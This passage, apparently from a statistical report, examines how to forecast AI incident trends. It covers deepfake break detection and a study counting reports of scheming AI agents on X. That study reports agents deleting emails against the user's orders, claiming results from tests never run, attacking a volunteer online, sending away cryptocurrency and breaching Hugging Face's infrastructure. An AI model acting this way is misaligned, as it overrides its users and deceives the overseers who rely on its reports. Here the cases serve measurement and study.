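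Search interest measures Google searches for "deepfake" on a scale of 0 to 100. A rise of one standard deviation was associated with 88% more incidents, but the association was not statistically significant (p = 0.121). The 95% interval runs from 15% fewer incidents to about four times as many, so the data are compatible with a large media effect or none. Incidents may also increase searches, since a famous case such as the Taylor Swift deepfakes of January 2024 makes people search for the word. Adjusting for searches may then remove some of the growth in harm along with the effect of publicity. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that no adjustment can fully separate growth in harm from the database's contributors looking harder for incidents. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, give a similar warning about the 499 incidents they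 classified by hand.

The risk signal is the logarithm of the ratio of the actual incident count to the count predicted by the regression, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. A positive value means there were more incidents than predicted. The prediction already includes a trend over time, so the signal measures only departures from that trend, not the rate of harm. With time measured in years, the fitted trend falls until about August 2020 and then rises nearly sixfold by September 2025.

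The signal can therefore move in the opposite direction to the count. In July 2020 it dropped from an average of −0.05 to −0.83, and Abraham and colleagues describe the following months as "COVID-era suppression". Recorded incidents rose slightly, from 0.2 to 0.3 a month, but the signal fell because the regression predicted a larger rise.

Months without incidents are another problem, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and an analyst has to substitute some small number. At least 47 of the 70 months before 2023 had no incidents. Even if the regression is exactly right, the choice of substitute can create an apparent break. When the expected count rises from 0.3 to 7 a month, the average signal before rescaling falls from 0.72 to −0.08 if each zero is replaced with 0.5, but rises from −0.47 to −0.08 if each is replaced with 0.1. A break search could therefore report a shift in either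 direction, depending on the substitute.

#### The choice of dispersion value

The regression also needs a dispersion value, which sets how widely counts scatter around their expected level. In the negative binomial model, the variance is mean + mean²/*k*, and the dispersion value is 1/*k*.

Abraham and colleagues used a dispersion value of 1.5, although 0.5 made the data about 200,000 times as probable. They explained that lower values left the residuals, the departures from the fitted curve, too smooth for the break search. In effect, they chose a worse model to leave more structure to find. A high dispersion value reduces the influence of busy months on the fitted curve, so the curve can miss those months by more.

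Their explanation also conflicts with their figures. They report that dispersion values below 1 bring the ratio of actual to assumed scatter close to zero, but that ratio was 1.85 with a dispersion of zero (the Poisson model) and 0.48 with 1.5, so at 0.5 it should lie between the two. The choice of dispersion value did not create the broad pattern, however, because they found a low period followed by a high one at 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0.

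### How PELT chooses breaks

Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, introduced PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), the method that Abraham and colleagues also used on the self-driving series. It chooses the breaks that minimise:

**sum of the costs of all segments + penalty × number of breaks**

For level shifts, a segment's cost is usually the sum of squared deviations from its average. As a single segment, the series 2, 3, 1, 7, 8, 6 has an average of 4.5 and a cost of 41.5. A break after the third value gives two segments with averages of 2 and 7 and lowers the total cost by 37.5, to 4. A second break would lower it by at most 1.5. With a penalty of 3 per break, PELT keeps only the first.

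The algorithm works through the series from the start. At each month it considers every possible date for the most recent break and adds the cost since then to the best solution already found for the earlier months. It drops dates that can no longer be part of the best solution. This pruning doesn't change the answer, and the time it saves matters for series with many thousands of values but not for one with 103.

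The penalty determines how many breaks PELT finds. Killick and colleagues list two common choices for each parameter that a break adds, either 2 or the logarithm of the number of observations. For 103 months, the logarithmic penalty is 4.6 if the new average is the only added parameter and 9.3 if the date of the break also counts. Abraham and colleagues tried penalties from 0.5 to 10.

| Penalty | Segments found |
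|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1.0–2.5 | 5 |
| 3.0–7.5 | 3 |
| 8.0–10.0 | 2 |

They preferred three segments because that result held over the widest range. The signal averaged −0.05 until June 2020, −0.83 from then until February 2022, and +0.43 from March 2022. They set the threshold for a raised level at +0.14, so the first two segments formed a single dormant period of 60 months, followed by 43 months of raised risk.

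### When the rise began

The raised level is an average over 43 months, and the signal was not high in all of them. Abraham and colleagues grouped months by the level and direction of the signal, and 13 of the 43 fell into low-risk groups. Judging from the published averages, the two-level pattern explains only about 13% of the signal's variation.

The five-segment version dates the main rise to January 2023, when the raw count also surged. Comparing its averages with those of the three-segment version gives an average signal of only about 0.1 for March to December 2022, below the paper's threshold for raised risk. That was higher than in the low months before it, but roughly the same as from 2017 to mid-2020. From January 2023 to January 2025 the signal averaged 0.69.

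The averages also imply that the database has only about seven to ten deepfake incidents from those ten months of 2022. The signal is logarithmic, so even a few incidents can move it. If 0.5 replaces zero, going from no incidents to one moves it as much as going from 10 to 20. Something may well have changed in 2022, but the evidence that risk rose long before the count did is weak.

The date also depends on the settings. When Abraham and colleagues repeated the analysis with different half-lives for GitHub stars, the main break fell in February 2022 with half-lives of 6 and 12 months, and in September 2021 with 24 months. The main analysis had used the same 24-month half-life and penalty of 3, but it put the break in March 2022 and found one fewer segment.

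In both the three-segment and five-segment versions, every break falls a multiple of five months after the series begins, so the software probably considered only every fifth month, as in the self-driving analysis. If so, a break reported in March 2022 could reflect a change a few months earlier or later, even if the rest of the model is right.

#### The tools said to explain it

Abraham and colleagues link the March 2022 break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. But their list of tools says Roop "triggered the 2023 viral explosion", so Roop could help explain a rise in 2023 but not one in early 2022. The list gives no date for FaceFusion, so the paper includes no dated release that matches the break.

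A similar problem affects their finding that a TikTok policy update in August 2020 reduced deepfake risk. They compared the signal in the three months before the update with the three months after and found a large, significant fall. At 0.3 incidents a month, though, those six months would contain about two incidents, so a single incident more or less could decide the result.

### False breaks in correlated data

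Using PELT with a squared-error cost amounts to assuming that months vary independently around each segment's average. If high months tend to follow high months, several may occur in a row without any lasting change, and PELT can wrongly flag the run as a new level. The signal appears to be correlated over time, since Abraham and colleagues based the three-month window in their policy analysis on how its autocorrelation faded.

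Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, found that a larger penalty corrects for this surprisingly well, unless the correlation between neighbouring values exceeds about 0.5. If φ is that correlation and it fades geometrically, the usual adjustment is:

**adjusted penalty = ordinary penalty × (1 + φ)/(1 − φ)**

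With φ = 0.3, the ordinary penalty of 4.6 rises to 8.6, which leaves one break in the deepfake signal. With φ = 0.5, it rises to 13.9. By a rough calculation from the published averages, a single break improves the fit by 13.7 if placed in March 2022 and by 14.0 if placed in January 2023. Both gains are so close to 13.9 that the choice between no break and a break at either date would be nearly a tie. The penalty of 3 is low even for uncorrelated data. In 103 independent values with a standard deviation of 1 and no shift, it would produce at least one false break well over half the time.

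Recent studies report the same weakness. *Recursive Multiple Change Point Detection of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) found that PELT and several other methods detected many false breaks in simulated series with complex dependence. *Inference for Multiple Change-points in Piecewise Locally Stationary Time Series* (2026) found in simulations that a method that assumed each segment was stable divided smooth changes into several abrupt ones. This could easily happen with deepfakes, because any smooth growth that the regression curve misses remains in the signal.

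Wilkie, Eckley and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting interpolation errors in infant mortality counts*, built a test for a sudden shift in Poisson counts that also have a steady percentage trend. When they applied it to simulated negative binomial series with no shift, it reported a shift in 86.6% of them, against an intended 5%. Raising the threshold removed the excess false alarms, but the test then found a real shift within five periods of its true date in at most 29% of series. It also sometimes falsely flagged rapid exponential growth near the end of a series as a shift. Wilkie and colleagues therefore use the results to rank places for closer investigation, without declaring that a shift has occurred.

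A better approach is to include the correlation in the model used to search for breaks, as *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) and Romano and colleagues both do. But Romano and colleagues warn that a wandering average can look almost like a constant average with strongly correlated noise. Long memory can also look like a level shift. *Changepoint Detection* (2021) found that shifting trends explained the central England temperature record better than long memory did, but noted that such comparisons need long records.

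An independent series would be more informative than another test on the same data. *Guidance note on best statistical practices for TOAR analyses* (2023) recommends checking nearby stations when a break in ozone measurements has no known cause. Police reports of voice-cloning fraud could provide a similar comparison for deepfake incidents, if they covered the same years and did not depend on news coverage.

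In Abraham and colleagues' checks, the broad pattern of a low period followed by a high one held at every dispersion value and half-life they tried, and at penalties from 3.0 to 7.5. But every version used the same incidents, a logarithmic signal and a search that ignores correlation, so the checks cannot detect errors from those choices. The stability across risk thresholds is also weaker evidence than it seems, because any threshold between the levels of two segments will separate them.

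### Forecasting after a level shift

Suppose independent Poisson counts average 10 a month for three years and then jump to an average of 30. Three months later, the average of all 39 months is about 11.5, while the average of the last three months typically misses the new level by about 3. If the jump is instead from 10 to 11, the three-month average is typically off by about 1.9 and the 39-month average by about 1. Old data should therefore get little weight after a large shift, but they can still help after a small one.

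With deepfakes, the forecast depends heavily on which break the forecaster accepts.

| Months used | Average incidents per month |
|---|---|
| All, from March 2017 | 2.9 |
| From March 2022 | 6.5 |
| From January 2023 | 8.3 |
| From February 2025 | 13.2 |

Abraham and colleagues forecast the next 12 months with three standard models.

| Model | Incidents per month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 2.6 | 0–6 |
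| ARIMA | 8.8 | 5–12 |
| Prophet | 16.4 | 12–21 |

The Gaussian process forecast returns towards a long-run average and is close to the average of all 103 months. The model appears to give the quiet years before 2022 too much weight. Prophet extends the recent growth. The two models' intervals do not overlap, so at least one model greatly understates its uncertainty. The average of all three models' forecasts is 9.3, which lies outside both intervals. Abraham and colleagues sensibly recommend planning for several scenarios.

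Even if the risk signal, tool index and search interest all stay the same, the regression's time trend makes the expected count about 2.1 times as high in September 2026 as a year earlier. By the end of 2030 it would be more than 200 times as high. This trend may describe the past adequately, but it is useless for a long forecast.

Some shifts are temporary. Filosi, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable model selection for count time series with structural breaks*, studied weekly organ transplants in the United States and Italy, which fell sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic. They set the date of the break from outside knowledge, used count models that allowed for correlation between weeks, and tested forecasts 4, 8 and 12 weeks ahead. Transplants from deceased donors returned towards their earlier level in both countries, while American transplants from living donors did so more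 slowly. When a shift has a known and temporary cause, data from before it can become useful again. Deepfake tools are unlikely to disappear, since people can keep copies of open-source software, but press attention might fade.

Even correctly identifying a break does not show when the next one will occur. Two or three breaks in eight years are too few to estimate how often they happen, and the next may depend on a product launch or a change in how editors search. Missing a break can have serious consequences. According to *Tests for constancy of model parameters Over time* (2026), the Dutch Ombudsman began an investigation because officials had poorly predicted the capacity needed for compulsory psychiatric treatment, and the data turned out to contain a structural break.

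A forecaster can watch for a new break as counts arrive, but detection takes time. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) notes that detectors that ignore correlation need a higher threshold to avoid false alarms, which makes them less sensitive. Suppose the average deepfake count rises from 13 a month to 20. With a dispersion value of 0.5, the new monthly counts would have a standard deviation of about 15. A forecaster would need about 18 months of data after the rise for the new average to be two standard errors above the old one, and reporting lag would leave the latest of those months incomplete.

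## Reports of misbehaving chatbots and agents, where use is hard to measure

For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used bookmarks on open-source projects as a rough proxy for exposure. Companies publish few figures on how much people use their AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as writing code or sorting email with little supervision. Two attempts to estimate a trend despite this seem to contradict each other. In a search of posts on X, reports of AI systems acting against their users' wishes rose almost fivefold in four months, while an index built for insurers showed use growing substantially faster than incidents.

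### How the X study found its incidents

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's developers or users did not intend. They also counted behaviour that was only covert or only contrary to the user's wishes. In one case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while the user told it to stop. In another, an AI system reported the results of tests it had never run. Journalists seldom cover such events, but users often post screenshots of them.

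| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that mention AI and a worrying behaviour or reaction, with an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a quick screening by a cheap language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removal of duplicates | 698 |

The quick screening kept borderline cases on purpose, so most of the 183,420 posts contain no convincing evidence. The scoring was stricter: to reach 5, a post needed a transcript or screenshot for which scheming-related behaviour was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error, and the model was instructed to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. The score measures the strength of the evidence more than the damage. The top-scoring incident, with an 8, was an agent that published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code.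 It counts as one incident, as does an agent that sent a stranger about $270,000 worth of cryptocurrency.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the model's scores on 52 posts with those of two experts. The model's scores agreed with the experts' consensus slightly better than the experts' scores agreed with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.77 against 0.70). But 52 posts are too few to measure the model's false alarm rate. Even with no mistakes in 52 posts, the true rate could be as high as about 6%, and only 0.5% of the screened posts reached a score of 5. If the model wrongly accepted one post in a thousand, about 180 of the 895 accepted posts would be false alarms.

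A constant error rate of that kind would make the growth look smaller than it was. About 31 of the first month's 65 incidents and 53 of the last month's 319 would be false alarms, so genuine incidents would have risen from 34 to 266, or nearly eightfold.

#### Removing duplicates

One event can produce many posts. The email deletion alone accounted for 112 of the 895, so counting each post as an incident would have created a large spike. The software first grouped posts with similar wording. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their wording was at least slightly similar. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reviewed every group of three or more posts by hand.

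Their corrections left some errors. They counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as five incidents, although by their own description two of the posts concern the deletion of one database, two concern the wiping of one codebase, and the fifth rounds up several agents' mistakes. The database deletion also appears to be one that *Fortune* reported in July 2025, three months before the study period began. A few errors like this barely change a total of 698, but they show that the series counts incidents by the date of the post, which can be much later than the event.

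### How strong the evidence for a rise is

The fivefold rise is from the first 32 days of the study to the last 32. Subtracting the counts for those two periods from the total gives the count for the 88 days between them.

| Period | Days | Incidents | Incidents per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 October–12 November 2025 | 32 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 13 November 2025–8 February 2026 | 88 | 314 | 3.6 |
| 9 February–12 March 2026 | 32 | 319 | 10.0 |

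If incidents had grown at a constant percentage rate from the first month to the last, there would have been about 416 in the middle period, 102 more than the study found. Much of the rise therefore seems to have come late, but there are too few incidents to tell whether they jumped suddenly in February or their growth was speeding up.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test to check whether chance could explain the difference. The test compares every day in one period with every day in the other, which gives 1,024 pairs for two 32-day periods. The later day had more incidents in about 99% of the pairs, with ties counted as half. The p-value is 5.2 × 10⁻¹², so chance variation between independent days cannot explain the rise.

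They also compared the rise with two measures of how much people on X were talking about the subject.

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the quick screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

A Poisson regression on the daily counts gave growth of about 47% a month. That estimate fell to about 27% when Shaffer Shane and colleagues added the daily numbers of both kinds of post to the model. Growing discussion may therefore account for a substantial part of the trend, though probably not all of it.

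The remaining trend is less certain than its p-value of 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ suggests. The variance of the daily counts was about 1.8 times what the Poisson model assumes, and correcting for that alone would raise the p-value to about 4 × 10⁻⁶. A negative binomial model gave a p-value of 0.006, perhaps because it assumed more scatter than the data contain. All of these tests also treat the days as independent, which would be wrong if one report led to others.

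### What could raise the count besides worse behaviour

The comparison with other posts corrects for how much people talk about AI, which is different from how much they use it. Someone who switches from a chatbot to a coding agent may not complain about AI more often, but now has a program that can delete files. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list nine releases of more capable models or agent software during the study. One, the open-source agent OpenClaw, came out in November 2025, so it was available for at most 12 days of the first month. Four of the nine date from February and March 2026, when the count was highest.

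General growth in use is unlikely to account for the whole rise. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. Spending that quadruples in a year grows about 1.6-fold in four months. The remaining threefold increase would have to come from something else, such as agents spreading faster than other AI products, people reporting more of what they see, or agents behaving worse.

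Longer tasks may explain part of the rise in incidents. Trout and colleagues also say that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. If people gave agents tasks twice as long, and the chance of misbehaviour per hour of work stayed the same, each task would produce about twice as many incidents. The number of tasks would then need to grow only 2.5-fold to explain the 4.9-fold rise. This calculation probably overstates the effect of task length, because people do not necessarily give agents the longest tasks the agents can complete.

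The quality of the posts could also have changed. A post without a transcript should score zero, however serious the event. If users learned to attach a clear screenshot, more of their posts would pass even if agents behaved as before. The count is sensitive to this because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the lowest passing score. Suppose three times as many cases scored 4 as scored 5, which is roughly the ratio of cases scoring 5 to cases scoring 6. If better screenshots had raised a tenth of the cases scoring 4 by one point, the total would have risen by about 155, or 22%.

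Merging duplicates keeps one famous event from being counted repeatedly, but it does not correct for the reports of other events that a viral post can prompt. A user who reads about the deleted emails may post about her own agent's misbehavior, which she would not otherwise have reported. Her post describes a separate event, so the study correctly counts it as a new incident.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues answer some of these objections. Their scoring instructions penalise jokes, promotion and attempts to attract attention, and the number of incidents grew much faster than the number of posts about scheming. They concede the other objections, and write that the rise could reflect more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in reporting or a greater tendency to scheme. A search of public posts cannot provide the total number of interactions in which a model could have schemed, which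 they say would be needed to measure that tendency.

### The months after March

Shaffer Shane and colleagues carried out the study at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which has continued the count through its Loss of Control Observatory. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the observatory's figures, gives 158 incidents for June (5.3 a day) and 306 for July (9.9 a day). In the 30 days to 7 August the rate reached 11.3 a day, just above the previous peak of 10.5 in March.

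Extending the study's growth of 47% a month would have predicted about 60 incidents a day by mid-July, six times the actual number. A forecaster who extrapolated from June and July would have expected the count to nearly double every month. From March to early August, the peak rate rose by only 8%.

The daily rate for April and May is harder to reconstruct because it is unclear when the observatory's count starts. The observatory had identified 1,664 incidents by 9 August. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) describes a total of more than 1,600 as covering 2026, but the original study began in October 2025. If the total includes the study's 698 incidents, the rate from mid-March to the end of May averaged about five a day. If it starts in January, the average was closer to eight. Both figures are below the March peak, so the daily count fell well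 before it rose again.

These comparisons assume that the observatory kept its search terms and scoring unchanged. The figures also depend on public posts on X, as The News International notes, so the fall and the recovery could both come from changes in what people chose to post. On 16 July, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had got into its infrastructure, according to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, and the news may have led more users to report their own agents. If the first half of July continued at June's pace, the rate after the disclosure would have been about 14 a day. Daily counts would show whether the rise began before or after the news.

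### When one report leads to another

Statisticians describe imitation of this kind with a self-exciting model, also called a Hawkes model after the statistician Alan Hawkes, who introduced it in 1971. In this model each event temporarily raises the chance of more events. Seismologists use the same idea for earthquakes and their aftershocks. In a common version:

**rate now = μ + sum over all earlier reports of *n* × β × e^(−β × days since the report)**

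The background rate μ is the number of reports people make each day without being prompted by earlier reports. Each report directly prompts an average of *n* more, after an average delay of 1/β days. Those reports prompt others in turn. If *n* is below 1, each unprompted report leads to an average of 1 + *n* + *n*² + … = 1/(1 − *n*) reports, including itself, so the average rate is μ/(1 − *n*) reports a day.

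With a background rate of two reports a day, the average is two a day without imitation and ten a day if *n* is 0.8. Imitation alone could therefore produce the whole rise in the X study, even if agents behaved the same way and people used them no more than before. That would require four out of five incidents in the last month to be responses to earlier ones, which seems high, but the published figures do not rule it out.

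Judging from the published t-test, the variance of the daily counts in the last month was at most about 1.9 times the mean. If *n* were 0.8 and follow-up reports arrived after half a day on average, the variance would have been about five times the mean. With the same *n*, an average delay of two or three days would spread out the bursts and reduce the variance enough to match the data.

Such slow bursts make monthly totals very unreliable. With *n* at 0.8 and an average delay of three days, a 32-day total that averages 320 has a standard deviation of about 70, compared with 18 if the reports were independent. The increase of 148 from June to July is nearly seven standard deviations for independent reports, but only about two for reports that cluster in this way.

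News about one database can also lead to new entries in another. The OECD monitor classed news coverage of the X study as an AI incident, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). In August it added another entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), for news of the observatory's July count. Neither entry records a new harmful event.

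#### How bursts differ from long memory

Bursts of reports and long memory (the Joseph effect) both make high periods follow high periods, but the effect of bursts fades much sooner. In the version above, the correlation between two moments shrinks by a factor of e^(−(1 − *n*)β) for each day between them. With *n* at 0.8 and a three-day delay, it falls by about 87% in 30 days. After a year almost none is left, whereas long memory with an *H* of 0.8 still leaves a correlation of 0.18.

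The distinction is less clear when *n* is close to 1, because each burst sets off another before it has died away. If the influence of a report also fades as a power law instead of exponentially, the counts can look like a long-memory series over a wide range of timescales.

After a burst, the count should return to its usual average within weeks, much sooner than it would under long memory. The fall from about 10 incidents a day in March to 5 in June fits a burst better than a permanent shift, but a wave of new products that users gradually learned to handle could also produce this pattern.

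Six monthly totals cannot separate these explanations. The usual rule for the local Whittle method would use three frequencies, giving a standard error of 0.29 for the memory parameter *d*, which is too large to tell strong long memory from none. Using the 152 daily counts would reduce the standard error to about 0.10, but they cover only five months, and slow bursts would still raise the estimate.

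More detail about each report would help more than a longer series of totals. An analyst who had the exact time of each post could estimate *n* directly and check whether reports cluster after famous cases. The date of the underlying event would help explain a burst of posts. Most of the new posts should describe recent events if agents are misbehaving more often, but the gap between event and post should lengthen if a viral post is reminding people of incidents from months ago.

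### An index that divides incidents by use

Trout and colleagues tried to account for exposure directly in their report on insuring AI agents, where they also argue that severity is rising. They combined several incident series into one index and several measures of use into another, then plotted the ratio of incidents to use. The ratio was falling because use was growing substantially faster than incidents.

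An index can combine measures with different units, such as spending and numbers of users. In an invented example, three incident series grow by factors of 2, 3 and 9 over two years, while two measures of use grow by factors of 6 and 12. The geometric mean, which suits growth factors because it averages them by multiplication, is 3.8 for incidents and 8.5 for use. Incidents relative to use have therefore fallen to 45% of their original level.

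Trout and colleagues checked whether their result depended on one or two unusual series by recalculating the ratio with each series left out in turn, and then with two left out. In the invented example, the ratio still falls when any one of the five series is left out, ending between 0.29 and 0.63. But leaving out the two slowest incident series gives a final ratio of 1.06, so the decline disappears.

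These checks cannot detect a bias that all the components share. If every incident series relies on journalists, and journalists lose interest in AI failures, each series will grow more slowly than the actual number of incidents, and leaving out any of them will not reveal the problem.

The index also has only three annual points, enough to show a decline but too few to tell whether it is steady, slowing or already over. A rise as sudden as the one in the X study could begin and end between two points.

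The incident index also mixes harms with misuse that was prevented. Suppose a company blocks 100 of 200 fraud attempts in one year and 180 of 200 the next. The number of successful frauds, which an insurer needs to know, falls by 80%, from 100 to 20. But a count that includes both blocked and successful attempts stays at 200, and a count of blocked attempts alone rises by 80%.

### How both findings can be true

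When use grows faster than the incident count, incidents per unit of use fall even as the count rises. The AI Incident Database's total grew by 55% in 2025, while business spending on advanced AI at least quadrupled, so recorded incidents per dollar of spending fell by at least 61%. Spending is only a rough measure of use, because prices change and much of the harm in the database involves ordinary consumers or criminals.

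The same arithmetic does not reconcile the X study with the index, because the study's incidents still rose about threefold relative to use, as measured by spending. But those incidents are a small and unusual part of all AI harm, so they can grow quickly while the total grows slowly. The following numbers are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI tasks | 100 million | 400 million |
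| Tasks given to agents | 1 million | 20 million |
| All incidents | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Incidents caused by agents | 10 | 100 |
| All incidents per million tasks | 10 | 5 |
| Agent incidents per million tasks of any kind | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Agent incidents per million agent tasks | 10 | 5 |

Agent incidents rise tenfold while total incidents per task fall by half, so the X study and the index would both be right. Dividing agent incidents by all AI tasks would suggest that agents had become 2.5 times as dangerous, but dividing them by the tasks agents performed shows that each agent task had become half as risky. An overall measure of use can therefore be worse than no measure when the risky kind of use is growing faster than the rest.

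If agents had performed only 5 million tasks in year 2 instead of 20 million, the risk per agent task would have doubled, and every other number in the table could have stayed the same. Only AI companies can count these tasks. The observatory has called on them to monitor and disclose serious loss-of-control incidents, which would give a better count than posts on X. To turn that count into a harm rate, the companies would also have to publish how many tasks their agents did, and preferably how long those tasks lasted.

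## One year's forecast computed under each effect

Few companies publish enough usage data to turn an incident count into a harm rate, but a forecaster can still calculate how much each effect would matter. The calculations start from the AI Incident Database's total for 2025, which was 362 incidents, or about 30 a month. The results are illustrations, not estimates of the real series.

### Next year's count

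If incidents are independent and the rate stays constant, next year's count has a standard deviation of about 19, the square root of 362. With long memory (the Joseph effect), the variance of a 12-month total is the monthly variance times 12^(2*H*). For a monthly variance of 30 and an *H* of 0.8, that is 30 × 12^1.6, or about 1,600, which gives a standard deviation of about 40.

That calculation probably understates the effect of long memory. A Poisson count that averages 30 has a variance of 30 from chance alone, so there is no variation in the underlying rate that could persist from month to month. If the counts instead follow a negative binomial distribution with *k* = 5, the monthly variance is 210, of which 180 comes from changes in the rate. The annual standard deviation is about 50 if those changes are independent from month to month, and about 100 if they have an *H* of 0.8.

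Regime drift moves the centre of the forecast. The expected count stays at 362 if growth stops and rises to about 560 if growth continues at 55%.

| Illustrative assumption | Expected count | Standard deviation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent incidents, constant rate | 362 | 19 | 325–400 |
| Long memory, monthly variance 30 | 362 | 40 | 285–440 |
| Rate varies independently each month | 362 | 50 | 265–460 |
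| Rate varies with long memory | 362 | 100 | 165–560 |
| Independent incidents, growth of 55% | 561 | 24 | 515–610 |

A count of 560 next year would be overwhelming evidence of growth under the first assumption, but only borderline evidence under the fourth.

The ranges also assume that the average is exactly 362. If that average is estimated from only one year's count, the error in the count adds to the error in the forecast, and the standard deviation for independent incidents rises from 19 to 27. Long memory can also shift the centre of the range. If the long-run average were 300, the best forecast from 2025's count alone would be about 332 with an *H* of 0.8, because about half of that year's excess over the average would persist.

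Over five years, drift matters far more than the other assumptions. The expected count in the fifth year is 362 without growth and about 3,240 with growth of 55% a year. The five-year total would be about 1,810 without growth and 8,110 with it. If the rate is constant, the smaller total has a standard deviation of 43 from chance alone, and long memory with a monthly variance of 30 raises that to 145. Both are small compared with the difference of about 6,300 between the totals. The count could also fall, so the total could be below 1,810.

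### Next year's total harm

Heavy tails (the Noah effect) hardly change the count, so they matter only when forecasting harm. Suppose exactly 362 incidents occur and their severities follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 unit and a tail exponent α of 1.5, so the chance of exceeding a severity *x* is *x* to the power −1.5. The mean severity is α/(α − 1) = 3 units, so the expected total harm is about 1,090 units.

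The chance that no incident exceeds *x* is (1 − *x*^(−1.5))^362. Setting this to 0.5 gives a median of about 65 for the year's largest incident. Setting it to 0.95 gives about 370, so in one year in twenty a single incident causes harm equal to more than a third of the total the forecaster expects for the year.

The typical total is about 1,015, somewhat below the mean, because rare disasters raise the mean. In nine years out of ten, the total lies between roughly 860 and 1,430. Even a forecaster who knew the exact count would therefore face an error of 20% to 30%.

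The results change greatly with α, which is difficult to estimate from a few large events.

| α | Expected total | Median largest incident | Largest incident exceeded in one year in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 600 | 12 | 35 |
| 1.5 | 1,090 | 65 | 370 |
| 1.2 | 2,170 | 184 | 1,610 |
| 0.74 | Infinite | 4,700 | 159,000 |

The last row uses the exponent that Henderson and colleagues found for the number of victims of cyber events. In reality, the size of the population or the economy would limit the harm. But when α is 1 or below, the expected total depends almost entirely on the size of that limit, and past incidents provide little information about it.

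### The order of testing

A forecaster should test for the effects in an order that keeps one from being mistaken for another. Abraham and colleagues used a similar order in their deepfake analysis but left out the last two steps.

| Step | Data needed | If the data are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix dates and definitions | Date of each event, first report and entry; one definition for all years | Forecast entries, not events |
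| 2. Correct for reporting lag | Dated copies of the database, or entry dates | Leave out the latest months |
| 3. Divide by exposure | Miles, tasks or conversations for the same systems and places | Use several scenarios for growth in use |
| 4. Look for breaks and rule changes | A record of changes in law, software and editors' searches | Compare forecasts from short and long periods |
| 5. Test what remains for long memory | Hundreds of months, preferably more | Show the range for several values of *H* |
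| 6. Fit severity separately | Losses or casualties for many incidents, including small ones | Forecast the count only, or show several values of α |

#### Dates, definitions and lag

Every later step depends on what the forecaster counts. Mengesha and colleagues recommend a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and the period covered. They used this format for their estimate of harmful chatbot conversations.

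A definition of an incident also has to cover repeated failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists as unresolved whether the same fault in many deployments of a model is one incident or many. Categories can become outdated too. A classification based on the AI methods in use before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Updating it helps describe new incidents, but their counts by category can't be compared with earlier ones unless someone also reclassifies the old incidents.

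The correction for reporting lag comes before the adjustment for exposure because use figures may be complete for months whose incidents are still being reported. Dividing incidents by use would then show a false fall in the harm rate. Abraham and colleagues typically excluded 8% to 13% of records because the report appeared before the event or more than five years after it. For self-driving incidents, they used a six-month correction window, which they say covers 95% of lags. But their fitted curve implies a median lag of 17 days and puts about 18% of lags beyond six months. A forecaster should check such a correction against older copies of the database.

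#### Exposure

Growth in use can look like a break in the count, so the count has to be corrected for exposure before searching for breaks. When no direct measurement of exposure exists, Mengesha and colleagues combine partial sources, and if that fails they ask experts for a plausible range. They abstain if the experts cannot agree or if the range spans more than a factor of 100. In their cases, they could not classify the trends in cyberattacks and deepfake scams. They classified voice-cloning fraud only by using a broad population as the denominator, because nobody knows how many people criminals tried to deceive.

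Without exposure data, a forecaster can give scenarios instead of one interval. Suppose the harm rate falls by 22.5% next year, while use and recording are uncertain.

| Illustrative count next year | Recording falls 20% | Recording unchanged | Recording rises 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use grows 30% | 292 | 365 | 456 |
| Use doubles | 449 | 561 | 701 |

The actual change in harm is the same across each row, although the highest count in the table is 2.4 times the lowest. A planner deciding how many database editors to hire can use the counts directly, but someone estimating how much harm will occur would need to compare the rows.

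Averaging scenarios can mislead, as it did with the three deepfake forecasts. If growth is equally likely to stop or to continue at 55%, the average forecast is about 462, which lies outside both 95% ranges. The forecaster should publish both ranges and their probabilities.

#### Breaks, memory and severity

The search for breaks comes before the test for long memory because a level shift can look like long memory. The search should start with known changes, such as a new reporting threshold, and use an algorithm such as PELT only to look for others. Even known events are hard to interpret in a small series. Abraham and colleagues examined 17 events in the history of self-driving cars, including fatal crashes and new regulations, and found no statistically significant effect from any of them after correcting for the number of tests. Of the eight events they expected to reduce incidents, incidents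 rose after four and fell after three.

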